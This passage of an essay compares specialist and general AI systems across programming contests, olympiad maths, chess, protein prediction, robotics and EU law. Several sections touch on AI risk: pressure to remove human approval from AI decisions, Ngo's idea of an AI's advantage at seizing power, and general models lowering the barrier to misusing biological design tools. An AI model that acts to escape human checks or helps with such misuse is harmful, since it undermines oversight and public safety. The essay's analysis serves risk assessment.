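| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
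| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but only 134 of these came from the extra training. The rest came from choosing better among the programs it had written. OpenAI's o3, which had more training by trial and error, was rated another 510 points higher. For the IOI test, where a gold medal required about 360 points, o3 also had newer training data.

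In the comparison, a newer generalist beat an older specialist. That doesn't show that specialisation was no longer useful, because OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have performed with the full procedure.

In 2025 OpenAI entered general models in several contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*). At the university-level International Collegiate Programming Contest, its models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company had trained no model specifically for that contest and used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison 2025). By the following summer, an OpenAI system had beaten every human in a contest run by AtCoder (The Decoder,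 *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*).

These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its training. A model that wasn't trained for a particular contest may still have practised on thousands of similar problems, so it could be a generalist with a lot of specialised experience.

A specialised system again outscored the best human in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's general Nemotron models on solutions that other general models had written for contest problems. At IOI 2026, their system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but it used up to 760 advanced processors, and the run was unofficial and unsupervised.

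Their earlier tests on IOI 2025 show what the fine-tuning contributed. Each score is for a single attempt, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano, the smaller model | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra, learning from DeepSeek's solutions | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron Ultra, learning from GLM-5.2's solutions | 45.5% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0% | – |

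Specialising made the small model much better at the job, enough to outperform the large one. But even the best specialist still did worse than GLM-5.2, the generalist that wrote its training examples.

The harness added much more. It submitted a varied selection of programs, then used their scores to write better ones, for up to five rounds. On IOI 2025, this raised the score of the version of Ultra trained on DeepSeek's solutions from 304 points to 502. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a gold-level score for the general model gpt-oss-120b with a different harness. Ficek and colleagues did not run GLM-5.2 with their own harness at IOI 2026, so their win doesn't show that they needed a specialised model.

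They also made final changes to the harness for that contest. Five later runs without these changes averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is within this range, so the changes may have made little difference.

### Olympiad mathematics

Specialised provers usually write each step of a proof in a formal language that a computer can check. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* says specialised models had previously done much better at the Olympiad than general ones. In July 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, earning gold-medal scores, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

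OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or the internet. In a statement reproduced by Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company hadn't used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A general method had caught up with the specialists, but neither winning model was available to the public. When researchers gave the same problems to public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none scored more than 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

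A contest score leaves out one advantage of a formal prover. A computer can check its proofs line by line, while a proof in ordinary language needs an expert reader. A mathematician with a 200-page proof might reasonably prefer the prover even if it solves fewer problems. But a generalist that learns to write formal proofs can have the same advantage.

### Chess and protein prediction

Chess suits specialists very well. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a computer can play millions of practice games. Suppose a language model that chose its own moves had a rating of 2700, the level of a leading grandmaster. Stockfish would be rated about 1,000 points higher, so by the rating formula the language model would score about one point every 317 games against it.

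Language models are improving too quickly for old matches to show how wide the gap is now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which general models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience. That result may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded at learning small games two months later.

A language model that runs Stockfish, a free chess engine, and always plays its suggested move is as strong as Stockfish. A judge has to say whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with all the tools it can use.

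Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. Its developers chose a design and training data specifically for predicting the shapes of proteins, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match it, unless that system had specialised parts.

AlphaFold competed against other specialised methods, so its success doesn't show how a generalist trained on the same scale would have done. We can still expect a specialist to do well here, because laboratories had spent decades working out protein structures, which gave AlphaFold examples to learn from and an exact standard to check its predictions against. A language model that needs a protein's shape would probably do best to run AlphaFold, just as it would run Stockfish for a chess move.

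### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison needs equal conditions, but which conditions should be equal depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether training on a variety of tasks helps should give both systems the same total amount of training. A buyer should compare what she can get for the same money, even if one company spent a thousand times as much on training.

| Keep equal | Warning sign |
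|---|---|
| Data | One system has newer examples, or more examples of this task |
| Computation | One system gets many more attempts or processors |
| Tools | Only one system can run code or see its scores and try again |
| Tuning | The developers adjust their own system but copy their rivals' scores from elsewhere |
| Date | One system is a generation newer |

*Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) compares a new robot model with π0.5 and another large generalist on the DexJoCo tasks. The researchers used the official scores for the generalists because retraining them might have introduced mistakes. That was sensible, but it leaves some doubt about the comparison, because the researchers could keep improving their own model while the generalists' scores stayed the same.

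They also trained their model separately on each task for 60,000 steps and jointly on all 11 tasks for 120,000. If the joint training was spread evenly, each task got about 11,000 steps. A lower score after joint training could therefore come from less training on each task rather than from negative transfer.

Small trials lead to many wrong conclusions. Barreiros and colleagues point out that 50 attempts usually leave a range of uncertainty 20 to 30 percentage points wide around a robot's success rate, so a robot that succeeds 60% of the time can easily look worse than one that succeeds 50% of the time. They think many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

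Developers may also learn to do well on a test without getting better at the job, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls "benchmaxxing". *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a different problem at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models. Some teams often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. If a team leaves out the trials that are going badly for its own model, that model will rank higher than it should.

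### When each side wins

Specialists do best when the task stays the same, each attempt gives clear feedback, and there is a lot of work to do. Chess meets the first two criteria, and protein prediction meets all three. Generalists do better when the work is varied, examples are scarce, or the goal keeps changing. In Toyota's trial, broad training helped most under unfamiliar conditions and with few demonstrations.

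The number of jobs matters because the cost of building a specialist comes before any savings. If it costs *F* to build and saves *s* per job compared with a generalist, it pays for itself after *F / s* jobs.

LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes training a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts with a 90% success rate, using about 131 hours of demonstrations and more than 5,000 hours of processor time. If demonstrators cost $30 an hour and processors cost $2 an hour, the training cost about $14,000, excluding the robots and the engineers. If the trained robot saved five cents a shirt, it would recover that amount after 280,000 shirts. A commercial laundry might fold that many in a few months, but a household that washes ten shirts a week would need more than 500 years.

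The calculation assumes that the job and the alternatives stay the same. If a hotel changes from T-shirts to bathrobes after 50,000 items, it may have to pay to train the specialist further. A better generalist can also overtake the specialist, as o3 did. This is much less likely when the specialist has a large advantage, as Stockfish does, than when it has a small one.

Safety and predictability can also justify a specialist that never saves as much time as it took to build. A hospital may prefer a machine that does one thing and that its staff can test thoroughly.

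### Generalists that make or use specialists

A buyer doesn't always have to choose between a specialist and a generalist, because a generalist can sometimes build a specialist. o3 sometimes wrote a simple, slow program to check the answers of its fast one, and that checker was a small specialist made for a single problem. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, argues that a general system can beat a narrow one only by creating a better narrow one. That is too strong, since o3 beat o1-ioi without first building a separate contest system.

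A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the closest thing to general intelligence may be an ability to produce specialised skills, as people do when they learn a trade.

Language models can already build simple specialists for robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 decisions a second, while the language models they tested could make fewer than one every two seconds. A model can avoid this problem by writing a control program that runs on its own. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

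The models could also train a new neural network to control the robot. On three simpler control tasks, nearly all of them did worse this way than by writing a program, because they also had to design the rewards and the practice. One exception was a game of keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent player.

A generalist can also supervise an existing specialist, but it has to know when to leave it alone. Suppose the specialist succeeds a fraction *p* of the time. The supervisor spoils a fraction *b* of its successes and rescues a fraction *r* of its failures. Together they succeed

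p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

of the time. If the specialist succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor spoils a tenth of those successes, it would have to rescue more than 90% of the failures to be worth having. If the specialist always fails, any rescue is an improvement.

The simulated kitchen tests by Berman and colleagues fit this pattern, since supervision by a language model lowered the robot model's success on familiar tasks. Claude Mythos Preview helped the robot model most on new tasks, but it did worse on familiar ones than two older Claude models because it interfered too often. Even older models followed the robot model's suggestions about equally often on familiar and new tasks.

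For a household robot, this suggests letting the specialist fold shirts without interruption as long as it has a good record of folding them, and bringing in the generalist when a shirt is inside out or the specialist has failed twice. Someone would still have to test the combination, since two good systems can work badly together.

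## What a superhuman narrow result means for risk, law and work

One mistake in interpreting a superhuman result at a single task is to infer general ability from it. In a Gresham College lecture, Rau (2023) described AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a milestone, partly because the game takes "a high degree of intuition and strategic thinking". The victory was not evidence that AlphaGo could advise an army or run a company.

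The other mistake is to assume that a system is harmless because it is narrow. In 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, although the software could only trade shares. Gwern Branwen explains in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that no high-speed trading firm can stay profitable if people check many of its decisions, so losses can mount before anyone finds the fault. A measure of a system's breadth doesn't show how much harm it can do, because that depends on what the system controls and how quickly someone can stop it.

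### The case for specialised systems

Specialised systems have some safety advantages. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. By this definition, a company that sells one product is specialised even if it employs accountants, lawyers and sales staff.

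A language model that accepts longer inputs is easier to adapt to new jobs, but it also gives an attacker more room to get around its safety rules. A general model also needs training data from all over the web, and harmful or private material is harder to find in a varied collection, just as a picture of a dog is harder to spot among 10,000 pictures of different things than among 10,000 pictures of sheep.

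El-Mhamdi and colleagues also draw on ordinary software engineering, where programmers build large systems from small parts and give each part only the access it needs. A program that finds the edge of a fleece needs camera images, but it doesn't need the internet or the farm's bank account. If someone hacks it, they can damage only what the program can access. Their best example of a specialised part is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does one thing, so experts have studied it thoroughly, and nearly all complex software now relies on it.

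In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler extends this approach to very capable AI. He proposes thinking of AI as "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services such as translation, aircraft design and the development of new services. The whole collection could do almost anything people wanted, although no single system in it would have broad goals of its own.

A translation service can draw on broad knowledge and still do only one job. Translating better may require knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each task takes in one text and produces another, and a system built to translate well and cheaply would use its knowledge only for that. Because developers train and improve the system separately, the product can stay fixed, so they can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it.

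A very large specialist system would lose much of the advantage that these arguments give to specialisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tie several of their security points to the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the variety of the data, and they acknowledge that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters.

A narrow task can also be hard to define. Nobody can write a complete specification of a good translation or a fair decision about hate speech, because it would be too long or because people disagree. Even in Go, which has exact rules, KataGo's weakness against rings went unnoticed for years. Thorough testing is more practical for a narrow task, but it is still necessary.

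Specialisation can also increase statistical error. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the expected total error by pooling the data and pulling the estimates towards a common value. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this as a compelling argument for general systems, but reply that it leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe. One malicious source can distort every estimate when data is pooled.

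### Joining specialists together

AI systems that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong describes a network of specialists as his standard picture of how AI could become dangerous, though he doubts that the specialists would be easy to connect. In his toy model, a system's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, so a severe weakness in one ability greatly reduces the system's power.

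| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Even generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, badly joined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| The same two, perfectly joined | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

If the first three take equal effort to build, as Armstrong supposes, a builder who wants power should choose the specialist. The last row extends his example to a perfect connection. A bad connection makes the pair weaker than one of its members, while a perfect one makes it twenty times as strong, so in this model the danger depends mostly on how well the parts work together.

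Language models have made such connections easier since Armstrong wrote in 2014, because they can write code and read the output of other programs. But they are still imperfect supervisors. When Berman and colleagues put language models in charge of a robot model, it did better on some new tasks but worse on some familiar ones.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that even a tool with no general intelligence becomes dangerous when a person combines it with her own. In the toy model, a tool that scores 100, 0 and 0 has no power by itself. If a person who scores 10 on everything fills its gaps, the pair has a power of 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, ten times hers alone. Another commenter replied that a narrow system can try only one approach, while a general one can search through many. That is a good reason to worry more about general systems, but a person using a narrow tool can also search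 for other approaches.

Testing each part separately will miss some faults that appear only when parts are combined. Twenty specialists form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model whose output goes straight into email replies. An attacker can use it to spread a spam worm, even though writing text and sending email are each harmless. They recommend checking what passes from one part to the next, which is easier when each part has a clearly defined job.

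Drexler claims that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a dangerous independent agent, but he doesn't claim that his model is safe in itself. He expects AI services to help criminals and to make addictive products possible, and he accepts that they could make it easier for someone to build such an agent.

### Why people give tools more autonomy

Gwern doubts that people will limit themselves to tool AIs, which give answers for people to act on, rather than use agent AIs, which act by themselves. A route planner is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Most people who ask for directions want to get somewhere, so he expects them to prefer the car if it works.

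Competition adds to the pressure, because a person who has to approve each decision limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose approval takes a share *h* of the time, and engineers make everything else *s* times as fast. The process then runs

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times as fast as before, a result known as Amdahl's law. If approval takes half of the time and the machine becomes ten times as fast, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. Without the approval, it would be 20 times as fast. The better the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing the person.

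The person may also stop being useful as a check. In advanced chess, people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

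Chess gives a clear result after every game, so players soon found out when human choices were doing more harm than good. A hospital or an army may not get such clear feedback, so it could keep a useless human check for years or remove a valuable one.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can decide what data to collect next and so learn more from fewer experiments. An agent can also choose just to answer questions, so once it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. But an agent that does better on average can still do much more damage when it fails. Autonomy may also add less to intelligence than he expects, because large language models get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text.

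The commercial part of Gwern's prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that warns of human extinction, says AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. So when a company promises that its product will never do more than give advice, a judge should ask what would stop the company or its customers from letting it act.

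### Comparative advantage instead of narrowness

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested asking where a system's comparative advantage lies instead of whether the system is narrow. The term comes from the economist David Ricardo, who used it to explain how two countries can both gain from trade by specialising in what each does relatively well, even if one of them makes everything more efficiently.

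Ngo's example is human evolution. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Human intelligence is general, but it is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Similarly, an AI that makes major scientific discoveries probably won't be narrow by present standards, but it might be much better at science than at seizing power. Ngo thinks that much of what people mean by "agency" is an advantage at tasks like seizing power.

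The proposal helps because it requires tests of dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Its weakness is that the balance between two abilities can stay the same while both grow. In this invented example, 1 is the level of a capable person.

| | Science | Seizing power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Later system | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Both systems have the same comparative advantage in science, but the later one is also ten times as good as a capable person at seizing power. For this reason, Ngo accepts that his question stops being useful at some point. He thinks it may still apply to the first systems that can do important scientific work, while people who see intelligence and agency as closely linked think it won't. Someone assessing a system can avoid relying on either view by asking for the absolute level of each dangerous ability as well as the comparison.

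### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are narrow systems that can be seriously misused. They learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules with a desired property. A prediction that helps one person look for a medicine may help another look for something harmful, and the program usually cannot distinguish between the two uses. Commenters on Armstrong's post worried in 2014 that this kind of tool would eventually fall into the wrong hands.

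The tool's narrowness limits the danger, because design is only one step. The user also has to know what to ask for and whether to believe the answer, and then has to make the molecule, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. A very high score at predicting how proteins behave is therefore not enough to judge how much a tool increases the risk of an attack.

A general model that can operate the tool removes some of these obstacles. It can install the software, turn a request in ordinary language into the right input, run the program many times and explain the results. This saves experts time and may let others use a tool they couldn't have run alone. Someone still has to do the laboratory work, although a model may be able to give advice about it. So the combination can become more dangerous even if the design tool doesn't change.

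Assessors could measure this with four groups of people working on a harmless task that needs similar skills. The figures here are invented.

| Share who succeed | Without the design tool | With the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the general model | 5% | 7% |
| With the general model | 10% | 30% |

The tool alone adds two percentage points and the model alone adds five, so someone who tested them separately might expect 12% from the pair, but the actual figure is 30%. Most of the increase comes from using the two together and would not appear in a report on either product alone.

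Safeguards can also apply at several points. The tool's developers can limit who uses it, the company behind the general model can train it to refuse certain requests, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are ordering. None of these safeguards has to work perfectly if the others are reasonably good.

### General-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes generality a legal category. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its provider sells it, and can be built into a variety of other products (Open Future, 2025). The definition gives models trained on large amounts of data as an example, and excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

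Companies need to know in advance whether this covers their model, so in July 2025 the Commission published the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

1. Its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
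2. It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

A model that meets the conditions may fall outside the category if it lacks significant generality, and a smaller model may qualify if it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

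The threshold corresponds roughly to a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. A model of this size would reach the threshold after

10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

tokens, or about 17 trillion. The Commission compared eight models that used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so at least one of them was slightly below the line.

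Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and may pose a systemic risk. The provider must then also test for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines.

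The first two rows of the next table follow examples that PYMNTS reports from the guidelines. The others are imaginary cases.

| Model | More than 10²³ operations | Listed type of output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of material | Yes | Yes | General-purpose |
| Model that only transcribes speech | Yes | Yes | Left out as too specialised |
| Small text model that does many tasks well | No | Yes | General-purpose, if someone shows how broad it is |
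| Robot model that does many chores | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Protein design model | Yes | No | Probably left out |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) also lists image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming among the specialised uses that the guidelines leave out. It adds that the Commission deliberately chose one figure that companies can estimate over a list of tasks and abilities. This is a practical choice, because a company can estimate its computation before training begins. But computation measures how much work went into a model, and the same amount could go into a weather forecaster or a chatbot.

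The test could therefore misclassify some systems. A small model can learn a lot from text a larger one wrote. If that text is publicly available, the computation used to write it doesn't count towards the small model's total, so a fairly broad model could stay below the line. The robot model in the table has the opposite problem. It could be more versatile than many chatbots, but its output consists of movements.

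A different harness can also change what a model can do while its training compute stays the same, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The exceptions are supposed to correct such mistakes, but they depend on the phrase "significant generality". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the guidelines for not defining the phrase, but says the vagueness is probably deliberate because the technology changes so fast. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show why counting a model's uses wouldn't settle how general it is. If a model translates posts on a social network, its use could be called "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and each label makes it look broader or narrower. Weighting uses by the money they earn doesn't work either, because Aladdin, the investment company BlackRock's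 software, would then probably count as more general than any language model.

The category also doesn't correspond to how dangerous a model is. The extra duties above 10²⁵ operations apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biological design tool could avoid them even if it were easy to misuse. Other laws may cover such a tool, but a regulator who relied on this category alone would make the second of the two mistakes.

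El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and they blame lobbying by large AI companies. They compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an eye specialist. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, which can apply to a product whether it runs on a specialised or a general model. But they are right that a specialised model shouldn't face stricter rules than a general one for the same job.

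A company that adapts a general model usually doesn't take over the model provider's duties. If a farm machinery maker fine-tuned a large model for shearing, the company would become a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, it would normally have to document only its own changes.

### Replacing a task and replacing a worker

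A narrow machine is a greater threat to people who specialise in its task than to people who do many different tasks. Suppose a farmhand spends 15% of her hours shearing and a contract shearer spends 90%. If a machine did all the shearing, the farmhand could use the time she saved to do 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as much of her other work. The shearer would lose most of the work farmers pay her for.

Even the shearer's job involves more than one task. The Australian robots left the belly, legs and neck for people to shear, so they would have changed her work before eliminating it. She might have ended up with only the awkward parts, at lower pay or with more strain on her back. A count of jobs wouldn't show these changes.

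El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw on the sociology of work to distinguish the task an employer sets from what the worker actually does. Workplace studies have repeatedly found that workers, managers and executives all go beyond their instructions. Automation has usually meant turning a skilled person's knowledge into simple, repeatable steps, which works badly for knowledge that people can't put into words. Machine learning weakens that limit, because a robot can learn to fold a shirt from demonstrations even if nobody could write down the rules for doing it.

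A narrow system helps less with the work between tasks. A farmhand on her way to fetch the sheep notices an open gate, closes it and checks whether any animals have got out. Nobody listed this as a task, so nobody would have collected demonstrations of it. A company that automated every item in her job description could still need her.

Buying a machine for each item would also be expensive, and few farms mend enough fences for a specialist machine to pay for itself. People will therefore keep doing rare tasks until a general-purpose machine can do them at little extra cost. That machine would have to move between tasks, cope with unfamiliar conditions and recognise what needs doing next. Household robots were far from this in February 2026, when Rivière and Denain found no chore at which a robot had reached even pilot deployment. Software that works through a computer doesn't need better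 robot hands, so office workers may face general systems sooner than farmhands do.

The number of jobs also depends on demand. Adam Smith described how dividing pin-making into eighteen operations made workers much more productive, but he added that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided. If a machine halves the human work per sheep, the total stays the same only if farmers shear twice as many sheep. That is unlikely, because cheaper shearing alone won't make most farmers double their flocks. Many more people might well buy software or legal advice if it were cheaper.

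Even if machines become better than people at everything, Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage implies that people could still be useful at whatever they do relatively well. But they might not earn enough to live on, and a shearer might still have to learn a new trade at fifty.

### Four verdicts

The table gives a verdict on four systems as researchers tested them. "Learning" means what the system can pick up without its engineers.

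| | Shearing robot, late 1980s | Go engine (KataGo, 2022) | Protein predictor (AlphaFold) | General model with tools (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the thinking | A program corrects the cutter's path; designers and operators do most of the rest | A trained network and a search program | A trained network; scientists choose the question and use the answer | The model, with a harness that keeps its notes or reasoning |
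| Breadth | The main fleece of a sheep | One game | The shapes of proteins | Many kinds of mental work |
| Learning | Almost none | None during a game | None during use | Learned the rules of unfamiliar games during the test |
| Tested range | Average-sized Merinos in good condition | Superhuman in normal play; lost 97.3% of games to an adversary | Proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out | Small games with fixed rules and no time pressure |
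| Risk | Injury to the sheep or the operator | Very low, unless someone relies on it against an opponent who knows its weakness | Low by itself; depends on who uses the results and with what other tools | Depends on what it can operate, so testers should assess each combination |
| EU general-purpose rules | Don't apply | Don't apply, because it only plays a game | Probably don't apply | Apply |
| Work | Could take over part of a shearer's job | Changes how players train and prepare | Saves laboratory work; researchers still choose and check | Could take over many tasks in one job; replacing the worker needs separate evidence |
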